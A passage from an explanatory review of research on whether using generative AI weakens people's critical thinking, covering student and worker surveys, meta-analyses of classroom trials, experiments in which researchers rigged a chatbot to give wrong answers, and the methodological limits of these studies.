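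A bigger study doesn't settle the matter for the wider public. In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a study of 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada who did work-like tasks with AI. By June the journal was investigating it, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Critics had argued that some of the results looked mathematically impossible. The study's author has replied to several criticisms and shown the journal proof of ethics approval. Even if the journal clears the study, it measured people's confidence and their reliance on AI, not their critical thinking.

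### Students who check what the AI tells them

A survey in Ukraine avoided one weakness of all these studies by testing students' critical thinking. Dziubanovska and Maslii (2025), in *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, surveyed 210 first- and second-year economics students and gave them an adapted version of the Watson–Glaser test, in which people draw inferences, recognise hidden assumptions and judge the strength of arguments. The average score was about 16 out of 26. Most of the students (69%) used generative AI for their studies at least several times a week.

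Students who checked AI output more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.586), as did those who consulted teachers or classmates when in doubt (0.385). Dziubanovska and Maslii conclude that verification matters for critical thinking, rather than use itself. They related the scores to how students handle AI's answers, not how often they ask for them, so their result doesn't contradict a negative link with heavy use. It also shows that regular users can differ a great deal.

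Taken alone, doubt went with slightly higher scores (0.276). But the researchers also used doubt, checking and consulting together to predict which students would be among the 54 who scored 18 or more. In that model, each extra standard deviation of checking multiplied the odds of a high score by 1.34, of consulting by 1.62 and of doubt by 0.77. So among students who checked and consulted equally often, the more doubtful ones were less likely to score 18 or more. Dziubanovska and Maslii suggest that doubt which does not lead to checking reflects uncertainty about oneself more than critical judgement.

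The evidence for that appealing idea is thin. The survey's only question about doubting AI's accuracy also asks whether students look for further arguments to confirm or disprove the answer, so it does not separate doubt from checking. The model is also only moderately good at identifying high scorers. Given one high scorer and one other student, it picks the high scorer 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The correlation of 0.586 is surprisingly large, too. A single question about checking predicts the total test score better than any of the test's five parts does (0.36 to 0.56), which would be odd even if checking mattered a lot.

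A survey in China also distinguished careless use from use in general. Hui Zhao and Huijuan Gu asked 487 undergraduates in Henan province about "thoughtless" use, meaning adopting AI text without evaluating or understanding it. Petrova (2026) reports in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn* that students who did this more were less able to direct their own learning, less confident in their abilities and less motivated. Thoughtless use is closer to acceptance than anything in the North American or British surveys. But the scale includes the statement that generative AI is more capable than the student at learning and solving problems. Students who agree with it are almost reporting low confidence in their own abilities, so the link with confidence is partly due to overlap between the two measures.

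Some students credit AI with improving their thinking. For *You are the Driver and AI is the Mate*, Mahama and Amadu (2025) surveyed 490 university students in Ghana and also interviewed some students. The students reported that AI sparked ideas and helped them evaluate things, and that they often adjusted or dismissed its suggestions. They also worried about becoming dependent on it. If the North American students' self-reports are taken seriously, these deserve some weight too.

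The North American survey has one advantage, though. Choudhuri and colleagues asked about study habits before they asked about AI, then looked for the link themselves, so their students did not need an opinion on whether AI was making them less critical. Mahama and Amadu were studying what students think AI does for them, and people who like a tool may well say that it helps.

### Reviews of classroom trials

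The most favourable results come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Most cover trials that compare students taught with AI to students taught without it. They usually express the difference as Hedges' g, the gap between the groups' averages in standard deviations. *Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI*, a typical example presented at a conference in April 2026, covers 24 trials from 2022 to 2025 and reports a g of 0.636 for higher-order thinking. This means the average student in the AI group would outscore about 74% of the comparison group.

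Other reviews agree on the direction:

- Tian and Zheng (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' 4C skills*, found a moderately positive effect across 39 trials on critical thinking, communication, collaboration and creativity taken together. Their trials go back to 2010, long before ChatGPT.
- *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* (2026) covers 56 studies with 5,215 participants. Its authors report a g of 0.692 for learning overall, and large gains in critical thinking.
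- *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes* (2026) covers 57 studies. Its authors report a g of 0.804 overall, with gains in higher-order thinking but hardly any change in metacognition.

This list no longer includes a widely read review that pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an effect size of g = 0.867 for learning performance. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reported many errors in how the reviewers extracted data from the original studies. The journal retracted the review on 22 April 2026 with Wang and Fan's *Retraction Note* (2026). According to GovTech, the publisher said that discrepancies had undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions.

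The surviving reviews also call for some caution. The three from 2026 cover the same few years of research, so they probably share many trials, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the effects are also too large to take at face value. The review of undergraduates reports a g of 2.331 for language skills, which would put the average AI user ahead of 99% of the comparison group. Hardly any teaching method has an effect that large. Results of this size usually mean that some trials were small or badly controlled, or that the AI group had help with what the researchers were measuring.

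The surveys disagree with the trials but don't discredit them, because the two look at different ways of using AI. In a trial, a teacher or researcher has usually decided what students will use the AI for, while surveys cover what students do when nobody has planned it. The same student could learn to critique a chatbot's argument in a seminar and later copy its answer to a problem set. The finding on metacognition also fits the surveys better than the other gains do. Reflection had the strongest negative link with AI use in North America, and AI-assisted teaching seems to have improved it less than other kinds of thinking.

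## What do people do when the AI gives them a wrong answer?

Most of the surveys relied on self-reports, and none measured how often people accept wrong answers. Shaw and Nave measured this in three experiments, published as a preprint in January 2026. They gave people puzzles and a chatbot that they had secretly set to be wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, people who asked the chatbot about a puzzle followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. But many people give the same wrong answers without help, so the chatbot caused fewer mistakes than this figure suggests.

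### The puzzles and the chatbot

Each person tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), a study of cooperation in a game, used a puzzle of this type. If three elves wrap three toys in an hour, how many elves would it take to wrap six toys in two hours? The answer is three, because three elves wrap three toys every hour and so wrap six in two hours. Six is tempting because it continues the pattern. In the question about the car's average speed, the tempting wrong answer is 50 km/h.

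These puzzles suit an experiment on AI errors because anyone who doubts an answer can check it in seconds, without special knowledge. Their main drawback is that they are well known. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that researchers have overused the classic questions, although scores still predict how well people do on other tasks that require overriding a first impression. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles, which makes it less likely that people remembered the answers.

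The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a window next to each puzzle, and using it was optional. People could ask it about unrelated topics such as Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards, as Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. For the elves puzzle, a wrong answer might have come with the explanation that twice as many toys need twice as many elves. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers dictated its answers.

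Across the three experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

### How the chatbot changed people's accuracy

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave tested 359 people in a university laboratory and gave 238 of them the chatbot. The 121 people without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had the chatbot and when it was wrong, so these differences measure the chatbot's effect, which a survey could not do.

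The percentages include puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot. They consulted it on slightly more than half. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* that people adopted wrong answers over 80% of the time, which is easy to misread as a share of all the puzzles. Of all the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% and followed it on about 42%.

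Many of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. We can estimate how many by assuming that the chatbot made no difference when people didn't ask it. In the second experiment, people who asked it once or never did about as well as people without it. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, and on this assumption the whole fall came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people asked. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives 27. So out of every 100 times that people asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, but they would have solved the puzzle without it in only about 27 of those cases.

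This fits what people do without AI. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints 2023 results in which 455 unaided people gave the tempting wrong answer to puzzles of this type 55% of the time and the right answer 38% of the time. Presumably, fewer people would have followed a chatbot that gave absurd answers, such as 400 elves, though it would have misled each person who did.

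Judging by how often they followed right and wrong answers, the chatbot users still leaned heavily towards acceptance (c = −1.14) and were weak at telling the two apart (d′ = 0.62). The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were about as weak at telling right from wrong advice, but they leaned towards rejecting it (c ≈ 0.6). This contrast arises partly because Berger and colleagues' rates cover only cases where people disagreed with the advice, while Shaw and Nave's also include people who already agreed with the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants had also chosen to ask the chatbot, and people who ask for an answer are presumably inclined to use it.

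Other research also suggests that people don't accept whatever an AI tells them. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), people consistently give too much weight to their own judgement, and they lose most by doing so when the adviser is very good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI based its advice on several kinds of data. Participants overrode between 35% and 44% of the wrong advice, depending on how the researchers presented it, compared with about 20% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

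### Confidence after wrong answers

At the end of the first experiment, people rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Those with the chatbot averaged 77.0, and those without it averaged 65.3. A small part of this extra confidence was justified. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people who didn't.

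Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, though, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were in each answer. Confidence was again higher when the chatbot was available (82.2 against 77.5), and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave described this confidence as one of two signatures of cognitive surrender. The other is that people whose chatbot gives wrong answers do worse than people without a chatbot.

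### Who followed the wrong answers

After the puzzles, people answered three questions about their trust in AI. In the first experiment, each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47 (95% interval 1.79 to 6.73). If someone with average trust follows wrong answers 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), someone one standard deviation higher would follow them about 93% of the time (odds of about 14 to 1), and someone one standard deviation lower would follow them about 54% of the time.

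The link with trust is much clearer here than in the surveys by Lee and colleagues and by Akgun and Toker, where general trust didn't predict whether people said they had thought critically. One possible reason is that Shaw and Nave recorded what people did. But they measured trust after the puzzles, which may have changed it. Suppose a woman notices that the chatbot is wrong about the elves. She rejects its answer and later gives AI a low trust rating because she caught it making a mistake. People who noticed nothing would keep following the chatbot and give it a higher rating. Trust would then be correlated with following the chatbot even if trust had no influence on anyone's answers. The ratings probably also reflect how much people trusted AI before they arrived, but the researchers would have had to ask about trust before the puzzles to separate that from the puzzles' effect.

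People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong answers. Shaw and Nave measured it with a two-minute test of 13 questions. Each extra standard deviation in score multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 0.23, which would lower the chance from 80% to 48% in the example above. These people may have been more careful, or they may have found the puzzles easier.

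Need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, had no detectable link with following wrong answers in the first experiment (odds ratio 0.74, p = 0.41). People who scored higher on it did solve more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps partly because they consulted it less often. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, each extra standard deviation in need for cognition roughly halved the odds that someone who had asked a wrong chatbot would follow it rather than reject its answer and solve the puzzle (odds ratio 0.46). An extra standard deviation multiplied those odds by 4.36 for trust and by 0.37 for fluid intelligence.

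### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment had 485 participants, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on six puzzles and did one, at a random point, without it. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

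Shaw and Nave found that hurried people did far better when a chatbot gave them the right answer than when they had no chatbot. But in the pooled data, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in both cases. Right answers from the chatbot therefore raised accuracy without making people less sensitive to time, although Shaw and Nave conclude that such answers can protect people against time pressure.

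The third experiment involved 450 people online. About half received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. The table gives the rates for all three experiments, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Experiment and group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ | c |
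|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

The negative d′ under time pressure is probably noise, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the chatbot. The last two rows show a much larger change. With money and feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones. They became more discerning, since suspicion alone would have made them reject more right answers too.

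Even with money and feedback, people did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles where it was wrong and 64.2% of those they did alone, a gap of 19 points. In the other group the gap was 12 points (30.7% and 42.4%). Each person did only one puzzle alone, so these gaps are imprecise, but nothing suggests that money and feedback reduced the harm. They made people better at the puzzles in general, but much of that improvement disappeared when the chatbot was wrong.

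Shaw and Nave also gave the money and the feedback to the same people, so they can't tell whether either would have been enough alone. Money gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes and perhaps also that the puzzles contain a trick. The distinction matters because employers can reward accuracy, but very few jobs provide feedback on each answer within seconds.

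### Does following a wrong answer show surrender?

Shaw and Nave pooled every case in which someone asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, and divided them by what the person did next:

- In 73.2% of cases, the person gave the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave count this as cognitive surrender.
- In 19.7%, the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. They count this as cognitive offloading, a confusing name for people who ended up finding the answer themselves.
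- In 7.1%, the person rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong.

With money and feedback, the share of people counted as surrendering fell to 57.9%, and the share who rejected the AI's answer and solved the puzzle rose to 37.1%. Under time pressure, only 6.2% rejected the answer and solved the puzzle.

They define surrender as adopting an answer with little or no scrutiny, but the split depends only on which answer people gave. The 73.2% would include someone who copied "six elves" without reading the explanation, which is surrender. It would also include someone who had mistakenly arrived at six already and asked the chatbot to check it, and someone who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. The split leaves out anyone who blindly copied a right answer. The true rate of surrender could therefore be higher or lower than 73.2%. Researchers could estimate it better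 by recording people's own answers before they ask the chatbot, or by having them think aloud.

Some people do describe full surrender. In focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students said they had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them. Some felt ashamed of relying on it instead of on their own knowledge. But one student, who used AI for parts of a project they had never programmed before, found it hard to tell whether the AI was on the right track because it changed so much at once. That student resembles the workers who could not judge a translation, and may have been willing to check the AI's work.

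Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable. In the 2023 results on similar puzzles, GPT-4 gave the right answer 96% of the time. A participant who knew ChatGPT from everyday use had good grounds for believing its answers to the puzzles, and no reason to suspect that somebody had rigged it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational. Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender to AI when it is right, and in the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw called it an open question when surrender is adaptive.

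The experiments therefore show what happens when a tool that people have reason to trust fails without warning, but not how often AI misleads people in daily life, where it would rarely get half of such simple questions wrong. The results are still some cause for concern, because real tools also fail without warning and checking an answer would have taken only seconds. A person who received three or four wrong answers out of seven had plenty of chances to notice, yet people who received more wrong answers were about as confident as the rest.

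Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a third system to the two in dual-process theory, intuition and deliberation, and call the result Tri-System Theory. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that this System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two. But nobody in the experiments got the same wrong answers from a classmate or a textbook, so we can't tell whether AI misled people more than any other trusted source would have.

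Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) also criticise the theory in *Before You Think*. They say it captures something important but faces significant challenges in its current form, and they prefer an account called System 0, which they helped to propose in 2024. Their disagreement is about how to describe the place of AI in human thinking, and it does not affect the accuracy figures.

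### Fewer people say "I don't know"

No other team seems to have directly repeated Shaw and Nave's experiments. The closest work is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Unlike Shaw and Nave's experiments, these measured whether people with access to AI still decline to answer when they don't know.

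The researchers asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a chatbot would tend to make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. People could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. In some groups, a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10 and "I don't know" cost nothing.

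| Experiment and group | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
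| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 1a, people could ask the live model each question, but it failed to reply to about a tenth of requests. From experiment 1b onwards, the researchers showed recorded wrong answers instead. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, as it does in many search engines. This made little difference, so the drop in "I don't know" answers does not depend on people deciding to ask the AI.

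TechRadar's *For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important* reported that only 3% of participants with AI were willing to say "I don't know". That figure is a share of answers, not of people, and it comes from experiment 1b, which had the widest gap. TechRadar also said the questions required critical thinking, although they mostly tested whether people remembered a film.

We should expect people to say "I don't know" less often when they gain a source of information. Someone who doesn't know the uniform's colour, looks it up and reports what he finds isn't pretending to know. The fall in right answers is more worrying. In the groups without money, people answered more questions with AI, but only 9.2% of their answers were right, compared with 27.5% without it, so they must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. This is also stronger evidence that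 the wrong advice caused the mistakes, because an invented detail about a film is less likely than "six elves" to match a mistake people would have made anyway.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know at the time, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Better-known chatbots, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest of the six questions right. Participants with AI also believed what it told them. In experiment 2, average confidence out of 100 was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it when no money was involved, and 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it when money was involved. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays whenever a person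 is more than 50% sure, so someone who is 73% sure should answer. The participants' mistake was to believe the AI, which left them little reason to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested what happens when the AI is usually right, in which case fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined money with feedback. These experiments hint at what money does alone, because Marcoccia and colleagues varied it without adding feedback. In their experiment 3, people with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In experiments 3 and 4, money raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 points among people with AI and made no detectable difference to people without it. So money alone makes people somewhat warier of AI. Money and feedback together produced a larger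 gain, 15 points, when Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong, but the tasks differ too much for us to credit the rest to feedback. People who doubt an answer about elves can work it out, but if they doubt the colour of a film uniform they have to remember it, look elsewhere or admit they don't know.

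## Do these studies measure critical thinking, and which way does the cause run?

Most of these studies asked people to describe their thinking, and few tested it. The surveys also can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less, because easy tasks, personality or the questionnaires could produce the same correlations. Shaw and Nave avoided many of these problems by assigning wrong answers at random, but they measured accuracy on puzzles, which is only one result of thinking critically.

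### Reporting one's own thinking

Lee and colleagues expected people to have trouble observing their own critical thinking, so they asked workers about outward signs of it, such as checking a source, and had those who said yes describe an example. This makes it harder to claim critical thinking that never happened, but it can still miss critical thinking that people don't notice. An accountant who has read thousands of invoices may spot a wrong total at a glance and not count that as critical thinking. Lau and colleagues make the similar point that practice can turn checking into a habit that takes little effort.

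Random mistakes would mostly weaken the correlations, but one of these mistakes is probably not random. Workers who were happy with the AI's output often confused an easier task with less critical thinking, and they presumably also had more confidence in the AI. Confidence would then correlate with reports of less effort even if nobody thought any less. This is a serious problem for the results on effort, where the correlations were already modest. It matters less for the main result, which came from asking workers directly whether they had thought critically.

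The closest evidence on how well self-rated critical thinking matches test scores concerns AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own AI literacy and also took a test of it. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled figure was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). Self-ratings therefore barely predicted test scores. The tests seem sound, since one of them correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge.

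All three studies come from one research programme, and Verí found that the correlation and p-value reported in the largest one are inconsistent. People may also judge their own habits more accurately than their knowledge of a new technology. So the result is a reason to distrust self-ratings of critical thinking until someone compares them with a test, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

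People can be wrong even about what they have just done. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had people answer medical questions with the help of an AI, logged their checking and also asked them about it. People given the plainest version of the AI said they had searched the internet for about 53% of the questions. The logs recorded searches for only about a third. Some people may have searched in another window, which the logs would have missed, but some probably overstated how much they checked.

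Reliance on self-report most weakens the surveys by Choudhuri and colleagues and by Gerlich, who asked about general habits and used no test. Their results measure how critically people believe they think. Dziubanovska and Maslii tested their students' critical thinking, but relied on the students' own reports of how often they checked AI output.

### When the two measures overlap

Choudhuri and colleagues made reflective scepticism half of their critical thinking score. Someone who questions most claims will probably also question a chatbot's, and so report less trust in it. A negative link between trust and critical thinking is therefore partly built into the score.

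Suppose that a critical thinking score has two halves, scepticism and openness, which correlate at 0.4, and that trust in AI correlates at −0.5 with scepticism and not at all with openness. Trust would then correlate at about −0.30 with the combined score. A reader would conclude that trusting students are less critical, although they are only less sceptical and just as open to other views. Researchers can check for this by reporting the two halves separately. If trusting students also score lower on openness, the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

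The overlap is probably not the main problem in this survey. If it were, trust would be most closely related to critical thinking, the score that contains scepticism. But on the researchers' index of how closely two scales are related, trust scored 0.53 with critical thinking and 0.84 with reflection, which has no scepticism scale. The overlap also matters less for the link between AI use and critical thinking, because a sceptical person can use a chatbot every day and check what it produces.

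### One questionnaire for cause and effect

A figure of 0.84 is surprisingly high, close to the 0.90 at which researchers usually treat two scales as measuring the same thing. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that trust affects reflection through AI use, but their path coefficients imply a correlation of only about −0.42. Correcting for unreliable questions raises the figure, but it would be close to 0.7 even without the correction. So something besides AI use connects students' answers about trust with their answers about reflection.

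One candidate is common method bias. This is correlation that arises because the same people answered both sets of questions in the same way and at the same time. Some students want to appear diligent, for example. They may overstate how much they reflect on their coursework and understate how much they rely on ChatGPT, which produces a negative link between the two. (Not every bias works in this direction. People who agree with every statement push correlations upwards, which would hide a negative link.)

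A person's general attitude to AI can also affect several of their answers at once. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature and rated how much time it saved. None had completed a full review with it, so the paper concludes that the ratings partly reflected their attitude to AI assistance.

Choudhuri and colleagues checked for common method bias with Harman's single-factor test, which analyses the answers to all the questions together and finds the single factor that explains the most variation. Researchers using this test conclude that bias is not a concern if that factor explains less than half of the variation. In this study, it explained 26.6%.

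This is weak reassurance, because a much smaller bias can create a sizeable correlation. For example, a survey might have eight scales of five questions each, four about AI and four about study habits, which measure eight unrelated things. Suppose 20% of the variation in each answer comes from how diligent the student wants to look, 40% from what the question is meant to measure, and 40% from chance. Averaging five questions cuts the chance part from 0.40 to 0.08, so every AI scale would correlate with every habit scale at about −0.29 (0.20 divided by 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.08). The largest single factor would account for only about a quarter of the variation, so the survey would easily pass the test even though all its findings were false.

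For each scale, their second check measured how well the other scales together predict it. All the results were below 2, which means the other scales account for less than half of the variation in any scale. The invented survey would also pass, with a result of about 1.3.

The example shows that a link as small as the −0.21 between AI use and need for understanding could come entirely from the way students answered, although the 20% is not an estimate of the real bias. The −0.66 between use and reflection would require a much stronger bias, or some real connection as well. The surveys by Gerlich, by Lee and colleagues, and by Akgun and Toker have the same weakness, since each measured the supposed cause and the supposed effect in one questionnaire. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about AI and about thinking some weeks apart, and can avoid most of it by recording what people do.

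### A scale made for AI use

Lau and colleagues tried to improve on general questionnaires with their Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which they developed in six studies with 1,341 people. They began with 90 statements adapted from three existing scales, including Sosu's, and ended with 13:

- Five are about verifying output, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable".
- Four are about understanding AI, such as "I try to understand why AI gives different answers".
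- Four are about wider consequences, such as how AI might affect the environment.

The researchers had planned separate questionnaire sections on scepticism and openness, but people's answers didn't divide that way. They dropped a statement about staying sceptical of AI information because answers to it correlated with answers in more than one section.

The scores are fairly stable. When people retook the scale, their two scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. The scores also relate to other measures mostly as expected, correlating at 0.70 with Sosu's general scale and at 0.36 with need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. They did not correlate with a measure of people's tendency to present themselves favourably (0.01), so high scores are less likely to come from a desire to look diligent.

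People with more positive attitudes to AI scored slightly lower on the scale in one study (−0.13), but the next study found no reliable link (0.14). More frequent AI users scored higher (0.26), whereas Choudhuri and colleagues and Gerlich found that heavier users rated themselves as less critical. This may be partly because people who are curious about AI both use it more and agree with statements about wanting to understand it. But frequent users also scored higher on the five statements about verification alone (0.23). They may check AI output more than other people and still consider themselves less critical in general.

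The scale did not predict scores on a short version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses the same kind of puzzle as Shaw and Nave's study. Lau and colleagues argue that these puzzles mostly test intelligence, numeracy and familiarity. They may be right, but we still can't assume that people who score high on the scale would have rejected the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's study.

To test whether the scale predicts how people handle AI output, the researchers had 191 people judge 12 statements presented by a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Half of the statements were false, and people could mark each one as correct, incorrect or unsure. Half of the statements came with a link to a relevant page, and the rest had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People who scored one point higher on the five-point scale judged an average of 6.9 percentage points more statements correctly,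 and scale scores accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy.

This is modest evidence that the scale predicts performance, but it doesn't show that high scorers check more. Participants reported their own checking afterwards, and the scale accounted for only 2% to 3% of the differences even in those reports. High scorers' advantage was clearest on statements without a useful link (10.3 points per scale point). With a useful link, the advantage was smaller and could have been chance (3.5 points, p = 0.12).

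Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere when the chatbot provided none. But high scorers may instead have known more about the topics, and the researchers did not measure prior knowledge. They may also have been more willing to guess. "Unsure" never counted as correct, so a person who guessed on six statements could expect to get three more right than a person who answered "unsure" to all six. To find out whether the scale predicts actual checking, researchers would have to record when participants look for evidence.

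### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Better measures would not settle the question of cause. Suppose workers do 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones with a chatbot. They are usually confident in the chatbot on the easy tasks and unsure of it on the hard ones. They check 30% of the answers on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones, and their confidence doesn't affect whether they check.

| Tasks | Checked when confident in the AI | Checked when unsure of the AI |
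|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Hard | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row will find that confident workers check far less. The gap is about as large as Lee and colleagues' model predicts for two extra points of confidence. But making these workers less confident would not make them check any more.

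The workers may also be checking the right tasks. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 2 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, and a check always finds the error. The workers' 110 checks would catch about 17 of the 22 errors, compared with about 12 if they spread the same number of checks evenly over all the tasks. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in their report on a research workshop, *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, when they ask at what point "lazy" becomes "resource reallocation".

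Regression can remove the effect of difficulty if researchers measure difficulty well. In the example, comparing easy tasks only with easy tasks and hard tasks only with hard ones makes the gap disappear. But suppose the researcher relies on workers' ratings of difficulty, which are right 80% of the time. Among the tasks rated easy, workers would check 33% of answers when confident and 55% when unsure. The gap would shrink only from 30 points to 22, even though confidence has no effect on checking.

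Lee and colleagues did not measure how difficult the tasks were, and suggest that future studies should. They did control for workers' confidence in doing the task themselves, which partly reflects how easy it is. But a task can be easy for a worker and hard for a chatbot, such as judging which colleague a blunt email would offend. They also did not measure what was at stake. The lack of these measures is probably the biggest obstacle to reading their main result as cause and effect.

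Their model gives each worker a separate baseline, but this doesn't fully rule out personality as an explanation, because the estimate still combines comparisons between one worker's tasks with comparisons between different workers. To separate the two, the researchers could subtract each worker's average confidence from her ratings and test whether she checks less on tasks where she is more confident than usual. This would control for everything about her that stays the same, including how much she enjoys thinking, but not for differences in difficulty between tasks.

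### Which way the cause could run

Several causal stories fit the same surveys:

- Confidence reduces checking. A worker believes that the chatbot is good at summaries, so she doesn't reread the report.
- Checking changes confidence. A lawyer looks up a case that the chatbot cited, finds that it doesn't exist and rates the chatbot lower. Lee and colleagues asked for ratings of tasks that workers had already done, so this may have happened in their data.
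- People who enjoy thinking rely on AI less, because they would rather work things out for themselves.
- Something else affects both, as age or education may have done in Gerlich's survey.
- Accepting answers over months or years weakens the habit of thinking, which leads people to accept even more. Choudhuri and colleagues call this a cognitive debt cycle.

A path model can't show which of these explanations is right. Choudhuri and colleagues ordered theirs from trust to use to thinking habits because their theory assumes that order. The reverse chain, from habits to use to trust, would imply exactly the same correlations, because the implied correlation between trust and habits is the product of the two links in either direction.

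There is some evidence that personality affects how people treat AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who enjoyed thinking more were less likely to follow a wrong chatbot, and answering seven puzzles is unlikely to have changed how much they enjoy thinking. The evidence that such people trust AI less is much weaker. Lau and colleagues found no consistent link between their scale and attitudes to AI, although the scale is only moderately related to enjoyment of thinking.

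### Experiments that try to change trust

To test directly whether trust reduces checking, researchers would have to change people's trust and record whether they check. Hardly any seem to have done this with chatbots. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) says that earlier work had not directly tested the question in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that checking may be a routine that doesn't depend on trust.

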